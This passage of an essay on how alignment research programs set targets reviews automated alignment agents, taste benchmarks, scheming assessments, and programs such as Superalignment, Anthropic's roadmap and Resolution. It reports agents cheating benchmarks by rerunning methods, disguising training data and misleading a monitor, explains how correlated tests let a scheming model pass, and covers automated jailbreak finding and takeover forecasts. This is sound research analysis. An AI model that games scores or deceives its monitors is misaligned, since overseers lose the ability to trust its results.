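Chen and colleagues combined the closed fractions with the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. The total is therefore 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.33. An agent cannot make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing better on the others. If it raises C from 0.6 to 0.64, C's closed fraction becomes 0.1 and the total rises to 0.29.

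This rule discourages agents from fitting a method to one benchmark, but it also makes luck matter more. The benchmarks had about 200 test questions on average. With that many questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 0.6 up or down by about 0.035, so the improvement in C that raised the total from 0 to 0.29 could easily be noise. Some agents realized this and reran the same method in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the researchers found in 1,601 attempts. Others disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format, or misled the monitor about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for its failure.

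The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with their top-scoring methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods that the researchers tested on larger models still worked at up to 4.7 times the size. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked with only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

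For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained on, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. The human participants earned $150 an hour, so one proposal could cost $1,200.

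Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers submitted ideas for others to implement and had no chance to revise them after seeing the results. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A person who could have run even one trial might have fixed some of these proposals. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and noise typically moved each measured score by 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. The hidden benchmarks and audits suggest that the improvements are real, but the size of the agents' lead is uncertain.

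The agents did not need much guidance from people. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although loose directions had helped in the April experiment. One reason may be that the August agents had all read the same literature survey and relied on it heavily. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same training technique from a 2023 paper.

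Another experiment came closer to what developers need. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It worked on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. At least on the audit, the best solution nearly matched the result of a full alignment program, scoring 65% compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples.

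A director could order agents to "reduce sycophancy on these benchmarks without harming the model's abilities", and they could do it in two days. This target meets the first two conditions well, and the hidden benchmarks and audits are reasonable evidence that it meets the third for sycophancy in ordinary conversation. But the researchers included only failures that had benchmarks, and used a model only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on all of them, so that improvement was possible and measurable. The ten failures are therefore not a random sample of alignment problems. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure would have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each trial slow. They did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

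### Which research is worth doing?

Somebody still has to choose the problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this, using a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions it had inferred from real research projects. Four people rated each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one rater was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimated human performance by checking how often ratings from the two people who had not discussed the proposals with that rater favored the same proposal.

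This selection was necessary because people agreed so little at first. Before discussion, their preferences matched 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% in the 65 comparisons where the rater was strongly confident, but agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49%. The proposals came from one model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so they may have been unusually similar in quality. Real applications to a funder probably differ more, so experts might agree about them more often.

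Recordings of the discussions show why the raters disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a patient manager could fix. In 23%, they disagreed about what would happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to a new setting, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More care would not remove the last two kinds of disagreement, which are to be expected in a field without a shared paradigm.

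One objection to the comparison is that neither side had long to think. Raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and the models wrote at most a few thousand words of reasoning. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, so more time might raise both the models' and the raters' scores. The raters also discussed each proposal in pairs for about four minutes before the final comparison, while the models worked alone. It is therefore more accurate to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

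The 60% is also weak evidence that even the best model has any skill. On 92 pairs, someone who guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored close to 60%. Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning suggests it was doing more than guessing. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it did very badly on the other 18. On those 18, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

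Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. So there is little sign that models' progress on other kinds of work is carrying over to this one.

Experiments with automated researchers show rapid progress where the problem is fixed and has a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code, so the test measured judgement about experiments rather than programming skill. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the human experts' level with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The uncertainty range for the ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but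 even the lower figure puts the model ahead of the best human attempt on each problem.

Both benchmarks are presented as measures of "taste", but they set different tasks and their results differ. In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem and decided what counted as progress, and the model learned from each experiment. In TASTE, the model had to judge in advance whether a question was worth asking. Formal mathematics is closer to TasteVal because a computer can check a proof, and this is part of the appeal of Resolution's plan to automate theory.

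*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) found a similar difference outside alignment. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared their proposals with work published in those fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, this test would penalise a model for having a better idea than anyone in the field, so it measures resemblance to human researchers more than the quality of the ideas.

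TASTE has the same weakness. Its answer key records what ten people preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict those people's choices, including their mistakes. A director could order researchers to build a model that scores 75% on TASTE, and an outsider could check the score, but the score would not show that the program was choosing better research.

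### How correct results can add up to a wrong assessment

Choosing between proposals is a fuzzy task, meaning that experts don't agree on the criteria for success. Deciding whether a new model is safe is another, and mistakes there could do more damage. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which developers start with an AI agent they are confident is not scheming and use it to help research how to align a slightly more capable successor. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is scheming. If that probability is low enough, the successor helps align the next model, and people do a smaller share of the work at each step.

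The first agent might sabotage this research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that honest agents and careful people could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers cannot safely test a very capable model directly, so they have to measure proxies.
2. Someone must then judge what each result implies about the real model. Suppose that researchers train a small model to lie and build a tool that detects the lies. Whether the tool would detect deception that a larger model had picked up by accident is a matter of opinion, and experts may share the same wrong opinion.
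3. Developers train agents partly on human approval. Where reviewers are reliably wrong, this training rewards agents for agreeing with them, so the errors that remain will be concentrated among those that reviewers miss.
4. Someone must also combine the results, and their uncertainties overlap in ways that nobody has fully mapped.
5. If the assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

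At the fourth step, a shared assumption can reverse a director's decision even if every paper is right. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Five papers each describe a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes a third of the time. The model passes all five. If the tests are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1:4 to 1:972, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose a schemer that can pass one test can pass them all, perhaps because all five tests assume that a model's stated reasoning is honest. Then five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is about 7.7%. A director who would accept a 1% risk should release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second, but could not tell from any single paper which case applied.

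Comparing the papers two at a time might not reveal the problem either. Suppose that three tests each miss half of all schemers, and that the third misses a schemer exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of these tests look independent, but all three miss a quarter of schemers, rather than the eighth they would miss if all three were independent.

Human research has these problems too, and Bowkis and colleagues think automation will make them worse. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They can produce far more papers than people can read closely. They may also make mistakes that no person would look for, such as saving a test as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested.

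In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity changed their minds. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. A program to align very capable systems may not be able to wait for later work to reveal its mistakes, so Bowkis and colleagues want agents to be reliable at fuzzy tasks before people depend on them.

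They see two ways to train such agents, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers, but they would need a way to check that the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, as in debate, which helps if the smaller ones are easier. But debate usually breaks a claim into logical steps that are simple to put back together, and the overlapping probabilities in a safety assessment are harder to combine.

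### Do the August results answer this argument?

The August study is consistent with Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a benchmark, rather than a person, determines whether a method works. But it shows that such tasks cover more of alignment than a pessimist might have expected. The agents needed no human judgement to find good methods, and even whether an improvement carried over to new situations could be tested automatically.

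People made the fuzzy judgements before the agents started. They decided which failures mattered, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark to check whether it measured what it claimed to, and wrote the rules about cheating. The agents could therefore work from a good specification. It is much less clear that they could have written one, and if models' performance on TASTE is representative, people should not yet rely on them to decide what to specify.

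The study also contains a small example of how correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if a model had clearly got worse. One of its three tests measured how well models follow instructions, using 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but scores on this test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, the chance of ten falls would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because the ten cases shared the same 200 questions and used only five different models. Still, the most likely explanation is that the training made models worse at following instructions. Each verdict of "no clear loss" was correct, but it would have been a mistake to treat ten passes as strong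 evidence of no loss.

The ten scores share a scale, so anyone could find this problem by looking at them together, and Chen and colleagues reported it themselves. An assessor combining ten studies of scheming would have no common scale. The studies might use different models, methods and definitions, and the assessor would have to guess how far their errors overlapped.

The study's safeguards also overlap, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating afterwards, and acted as both questioner and judge in the audits. If Claude models share a blind spot, such as a kind of flattery they do not recognise as sycophancy, an agent could produce a method that exploits it, and all of these checks might miss it. Some benchmarks use fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which provides a partly independent check. A central program could reduce the risk further by using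 models from different developers, although those models may have learned from much of the same text.

Agents cheated in both experiments, which is evidence for each side. Nobody predicted the tricks they used in April, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect of errors unlike human ones. But the researchers found the tricks, mostly because the score gave them something to investigate. In August the confirmed cheating was rare and achieved little. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a count of detected cheating does not measure how much people missed.

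The experiment in which Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 is the closest in these studies to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, because one model helped to align a more capable one. It produced a training set and an audit score, but not an overall safety assessment, which the researchers did not ask for. Someone would still have had to judge whether a model that scored 65% was safe to release, what the audit had failed to test, and how far to trust the score if a model recognised the audit.

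Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that might make this last step easier to specify. One team could have agents hide errors in research papers while another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. Or researchers could have agents continue from the notes of a project that finished after the agents' training data ends, then compare the agents' conclusions with what happened. A director could order either experiment today, because in each case somebody knows the answers. But as with planted flaws in models, a good result might not carry over to errors that arise by accident.

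## How do today's large alignment programs set their goals?

Several organisations already spend large sums on alignment research, and each has had to decide what to ask for. Four programs, two inside AI companies and two outside them, differ in their goals, tests of success, deadlines, budgets and ways of choosing projects.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 and put Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. The goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a large amount of computing power to align stronger systems. To get that far, the team would need to find ways to train models on tasks that people cannot check, search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside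 a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the other methods detected them.

According to a footnote in the announcement, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers it had solved the problem. Outsiders could use this standard to judge the result, but a manager could not use it to measure progress in the second year. The standard also depended on those researchers being able to agree. In Baig and colleagues' study, experienced safety researchers comparing proposals agreed about as often as chance would predict until they discussed the proposals.

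The budget was a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the budget would be only 2% of the total. In May 2024 Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The team still produced useful research. A December 2023 paper introduced the weak-to-strong problem and the score that Wen and colleagues later gave to their AI agents. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

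Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever did not make these complaints in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

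We can therefore learn little from Superalignment about whether researchers can solve alignment by a deadline, since it ended long before its deadline and mostly for other reasons. It does show that a promise of resources is weak if outsiders can't check it. A clearer target might also have helped the team defend its budget, because its leaders could have shown how much progress they had made and how much a lost month of computing would delay them.

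The automated researcher was a better-defined goal than alignment itself, and AI systems have since met part of it. In August 2026, well within OpenAI's four-year timeframe, Anthropic's agents outperformed experienced people's proposals for reducing failures that already had benchmarks. But models still choose poorly between research proposals. Whether these abilities amount to "a roughly human-level" researcher depends on which tasks count, and OpenAI had not specified them.

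### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, sets smaller goals with closer dates. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company hopes that announcing them will act as a "forcing function", because many of them require different departments to work together. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has failed to meet them. The public version gives no budget for any goal.

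One of the clearest successes came from a goal about misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways past these safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. The test would be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records "moderate confidence" in success, because the company had a technical path in mind but thought progress on the research might be hard to predict.

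Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September. The system and the human entrants worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

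The goal worked well as a target because the bounty hunters supplied a standard, and a jailbreak that fails to get past the classifier is fairly easy to recognise. However, the goal was to match or exceed the bounty hunters, while the report was supposed to show findings "more substantial in aggregate", which a tie would not satisfy. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only the biological classifiers.

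Comparing the best entries could also hide jailbreaks that the system missed. Suppose it finds one excellent jailbreak for a question, while people find ten others that are slightly less effective. The system would win the contest, but a defender who fixed only what it found would still be vulnerable to the other ten. Anthropic judged the overall comparison itself and has promised to publish more detail. The result is lopsided enough that the system is probably very good, but Anthropic wanted it to keep ahead of attackers with a government's resources, and beating bounty hunters is only a proxy for that.

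The roadmap's other early goals had more mixed results:

| Goal | Original deadline in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require and estimate the cost | 15 May | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
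| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July | Finished by 8 July |
| Systematically uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October | Partly achieved, retired on 19 October |

Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security partly because it expected greater benefits from having the same people work on more ordinary improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, however, it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the physical security controls in the original plan. Under a strict contract, this would have counted as a missed deadline and an incomplete delivery. A sensible manager might have made the same choices, and the public log at least shows outsiders what changed.

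### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic's alignment goal was to more systematically uphold Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic planned to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the document, and audit its models, using interpretability where this added something to tests of behaviour. It would also test the audits on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It had high confidence in the parts of the audits that did not need interpretability and moderate confidence in everything else.

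Anthropic did much of this. It kept the constitution current and included interpretability evidence in its published assessments of recent models. But it tested its own alignment arguments less than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

That last result is hard to interpret. Claude did the checking, and the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect. A clean result could mean that the data were fine, or that Claude missed problems because it shared the fault that caused them. Anthropic could test which is true by secretly planting some bad examples and counting how many Claude found, though Claude might still miss a kind of problem that nobody had thought to plant.

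The retired goal mostly described activities, such as keeping a document current and running audits. Anthropic could have completed every one without knowing whether Claude had become better aligned. A longer-term goal was closer to a result. Anthropic wanted serious violations of the constitution to be rare in real use unless someone had used a jailbreak. A director could turn this into a target by setting a maximum rate and having outsiders review a sample of conversations. But here too, Anthropic limited the goal to violations that Claude could detect.

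Anthropic says it is now reflecting on which alignment goals are most effective. As of 19 October, alignment was the only one of its roadmap's four areas without a dated goal, although the company still promised to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Anthropic has a separate goal for January 2027 to keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for problems, which should help catch some misaligned behaviour. It thinks AI might be able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and still expects to be auditing alignment consistently by then.

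The gap may exist because alignment is harder to turn into dated goals than security, because Anthropic's existing reviews already covered most of the goal, as it found with the training data, or both. Anthropic's interpretability team still has priorities for the next 6 to 18 months, so the lack of a roadmap goal doesn't mean the company has stopped planning alignment research.

### "The technical problems of AI safety are solved"

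Anthropic has also set a much broader aim. The first of five "pillars" in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The company says this means people can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.

This is a reasonable description of what the public wants, but it would make a poor contract specification. "Powerful" could refer to today's models or to a superintelligence. "Can" is also ambiguous, because one careful developer could show that safe development was possible while a careless one caused a disaster. Anthropic addresses the risk from careless developers separately, in a second pillar about making safe practices universal through industry norms and law. If the harms are irreversible, nobody can wait to see whether they happen before deciding that the problem is solved.

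Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has been cautious about how close the company is to this aim. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he first wrote for colleagues, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A test on current models could support his view of those models without doing much to settle whether his worry about future ones is justified.

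Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that people's opinion of the company depends on what they think would be enough to make AI safe. If safety mainly requires competent operations and people who care about it, Anthropic has faults it can fix. If the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for every company. The roadmap's successes fit this distinction, since a well-run company can schedule work like building a jailbreak finder and writing a report on data.

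Anthropic increasingly lets outsiders examine its conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August analysis. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find faults in its reasoning but will probably miss evidence that it left out. Anthropic has since promised some evaluators deeper access, and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such arrangements.

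### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, leaves most research decisions to the researchers. Its agenda sets out two broad challenges. The first, roughly containment, is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to. The second, roughly alignment, is to design systems that don't try in the first place. Both are broad enough to attract cryptographers, economists and cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers.

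According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. More than 800 teams applied, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000, which would pay three researchers for eighteen months if each costs £100,000 a year. That could support a new theorem or a modest experiment, but not the training of a leading model. Some projects also received computing power, and the institute's own alignment team can help shape the work.

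The fund chose from ideas that applicants submitted, with help from an expert advisory board. If reviewers agreed as weakly as the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, luck may have decided many of the awards. But the applications came from many fields and presumably differed more in quality than the proposals in that study. A fund with sixty projects can tolerate some bad choices more easily than a crash program with only one project.

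The money came from governments, charities and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million in early 2026, said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial, and that it wanted to support independent work, including conceptual approaches that researchers could pursue outside the leading companies. Its Superalignment announcement had given one team four years to solve the problem, which sounds very different, but Superalignment also offered outsiders $10 million, so OpenAI may not have changed its mind very much.

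There is no test for whether the Alignment Project as a whole has succeeded. Individual projects can meet their own goals, and the safety-case approach that Pfau, from the same institute, describes shows where some of the results might fit together. But a cryptographer and a cognitive scientist with separate grants don't have to make their results compatible. The fund also has no deadline for solving either challenge. The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, so a researcher who found something promising might have to look elsewhere for the money to continue.

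### Resolution

Resolution has a larger budget and far fewer teams. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute, where the alignment team focused on building up the field. At Resolution he wants to gather a critical mass of researchers in one organisation and spend heavily on automating their work.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and its only initial backer. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. If Resolution grows to 80 people, the top of its planned range, the grant will come to $2 million per person. Much of this will presumably pay for AI agents and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, since the organisation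 plans no large training runs.

Resolution's stated aim is to make progress towards alignment that people can trust more, or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. It is difficult for Resolution to fail by this standard, because both positive and negative findings count as success. But negative findings could be valuable. A director about to spend a billion dollars on a popular method would want to know if someone had proved that it could not work.

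Resolution's founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, Irving said the money is spread across several kinds of research because "we don't know what will work", and added that the AI companies don't know either. The initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the personalities that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. He doesn't expect all of them to succeed but hopes for a few useful results.

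Irving argues against relying on current methods because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. He thinks behaviour may change sharply once people can no longer supervise the models. He compares this to the board game Go, where a program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a stronger one. Similarly, a model could become very good at satisfying a weak supervisor while becoming worse at the actual task.

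Irving has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei since they both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as it became more capable. Irving's counterexample, from about 2022, is DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after its developers taught it to write poetry. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was weak and that better models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that developers should not rely on this so heavily. Sparrow and Go show that good results in one setting can fail to carry over to another, although they don't show what a superintelligence would do. The possibility of such failures is reason enough to fund some research that does not depend on testing the latest model.

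A problem with debate shows the kind of obstacle that Resolution hopes to find. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a human judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, but then found one she could not stop. The dishonest debater would make a long, complicated argument with a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, so the argument looked sound. Irving says that researchers still have no good solution, and that other methods in which AI helps to supervise AI could have the same problem.

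Researchers found this obstacle through experiments, but they can also describe it mathematically. Resolution wants to build simplified models of future AI systems and then prove that one training method works in them and another fails. Because a computer can check a proof, Irving expects theory to become easier to automate than much experimental work. He also says the AI companies do hardly any theory, so Resolution would not just repeat their research with less money.

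A checked proof meets the first two conditions for a well-posed target very well. It meets the third less well because it applies to the simplified model, and someone has to judge whether real training resembles that model closely enough. Reed raised a version of this worry when he asked what theorists were aiming at in a problem as poorly specified as alignment. Irving replied mainly by explaining why companies have learned to trust experiments. Elsewhere in the interview, he said he wants comparisons between methods that the companies could then test on their own systems. Those tests would give some evidence on the third condition, but again only for models that exist.

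Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years, so he is at least as worried about time as Superalignment's founders were. But he has not promised a solution by any date. Resolution would also have trouble setting one deadline for both a theorem about debate and a philosophical account of a model's values.

### A proposal to measure the difficulty first

If nobody knows what will work, a central program might begin by finding out how hard alignment is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes this a priority for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence. It cites Anthropic's admission that developing safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The leaders of the Manhattan Project wanted trial units of their isotope separators for a similar reason before they paid for full-sized plants.

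It would be evidence that alignment is hard if problems the project tracked, such as reward hacking and jailbreaks, proved stubborn, while finding fixes that kept working as models grew would suggest that it is easier. Hastings-Woodhouse would also give each approach its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed, and let teams merge if one direction looked especially promising. In this respect, a highly centralised project would at first look rather like Resolution.

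These measurements are useful only if the results would differ depending on whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose the project's leaders initially think the two are equally likely, then see reward hacking fall as models grow. If this result has a 90% chance of appearing when alignment is easy and a 60% chance when it is hard, they should raise their estimate that it is easy from 50% to 60%. If the fall is equally likely in either case because models recognise tests, they should not change their estimate. Irving's argument about superintelligence gives another reason for caution, since a remedy may work on every model up to human level and then fail.

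Even so, "find out whether we are on track" is a better first order than "solve alignment", because a team could honestly report that the answer was no. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several ways to make such a report matter. One group would estimate the risks and a different group would manage them, so that nobody would assess their own work. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from training its next model.

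None of the four real programs has an equivalent of that board. Anthropic comes closest because it controls the models whose safety it studies. But its critic Nathan Calvin complained that the latest version of its safety policy had dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The Alignment Project and Resolution could publish alarming results, but neither could make a developer act on them.

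### Which powers the programs use

The four programs have different combinations of the five powers of central direction:

| Power | Superalignment | Anthropic's roadmap | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Yes | Yes, though its alignment goal is under review | Two broad challenges | A broad aim |
| Divide the work | Yes | Yes | No, applicants propose it | By research area, with autonomous directors |
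| Allocate people and money | Partly, since OpenAI controlled the chips | Yes | Money and some computing power | Yes |
| Fix a deadline | Yes | Yes, but none now for alignment | Only for each grant | No |
| Judge the results | Left to the research community | Yes | Chooses proposals, with no test for the whole | Has proofs to check, but no test for the whole |

Anthropic used all five powers when it ordered the jailbreak finder, and the work finished early, but that project concerned misuse and had a ready-made standard. Superalignment came closest to a crash program for alignment itself, but its leaders did not control the resources OpenAI had promised them. The other two programs exercise less control partly by design. A fund for outside researchers cannot easily give orders, and Resolution's founders want the directors to follow their own judgement. These two programs' caution about deadlines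 is therefore only modest evidence that alignment is too poorly defined for deadlines.

The programs have had the most trouble judging results. A funder can tie money to results only if someone can recognise them. Resolution's funder tied the last $52 million to hiring and computing needs, which are much easier to check than progress towards aligning a superintelligence.

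## Does a short deadline justify concentrating effort before the target is settled?

A supporter of a crash program can accept most doubts about how to define alignment and still want to start at once. If AI systems may surpass people within a few years, researchers do better to pursue a roughly right target now than to find an excellent one too late. This argument depends on forecasts of how soon such systems will arrive, and on the assumption that people who are short of time should put all their effort in one place.

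### How little time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also puts the chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

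Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now does part of the research. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

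The group's view has also changed a lot in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario. By November, the group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of that scenario. These are different measures, but a director should be wary of building a program around any single date.

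Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a similar warning the same month. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down.

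Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind sees about a 20% chance of an explosion in AI abilities before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, the two agreed that a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan.

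These forecasts affect how much we lose by waiting. Suppose it takes a year to settle on a better target, and that the better target is useless if superintelligence arrives first. On Christiano's figure, the better target would be ready in time in only two-thirds of cases, so to justify the wait it would have to be 1.5 times as likely to lead to success as the rough one. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is about 10% a year, so the better target would need to be only about 1.1 times as likely. This comparison is biased towards starting now, because it assumes that a program launched today could finish even if superintelligence arrived within months.

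If Christiano is right, waiting a year for a perfect definition would be a poor plan. But a director who starts today can still choose whether to back one definition or several.

### Running several approaches at once

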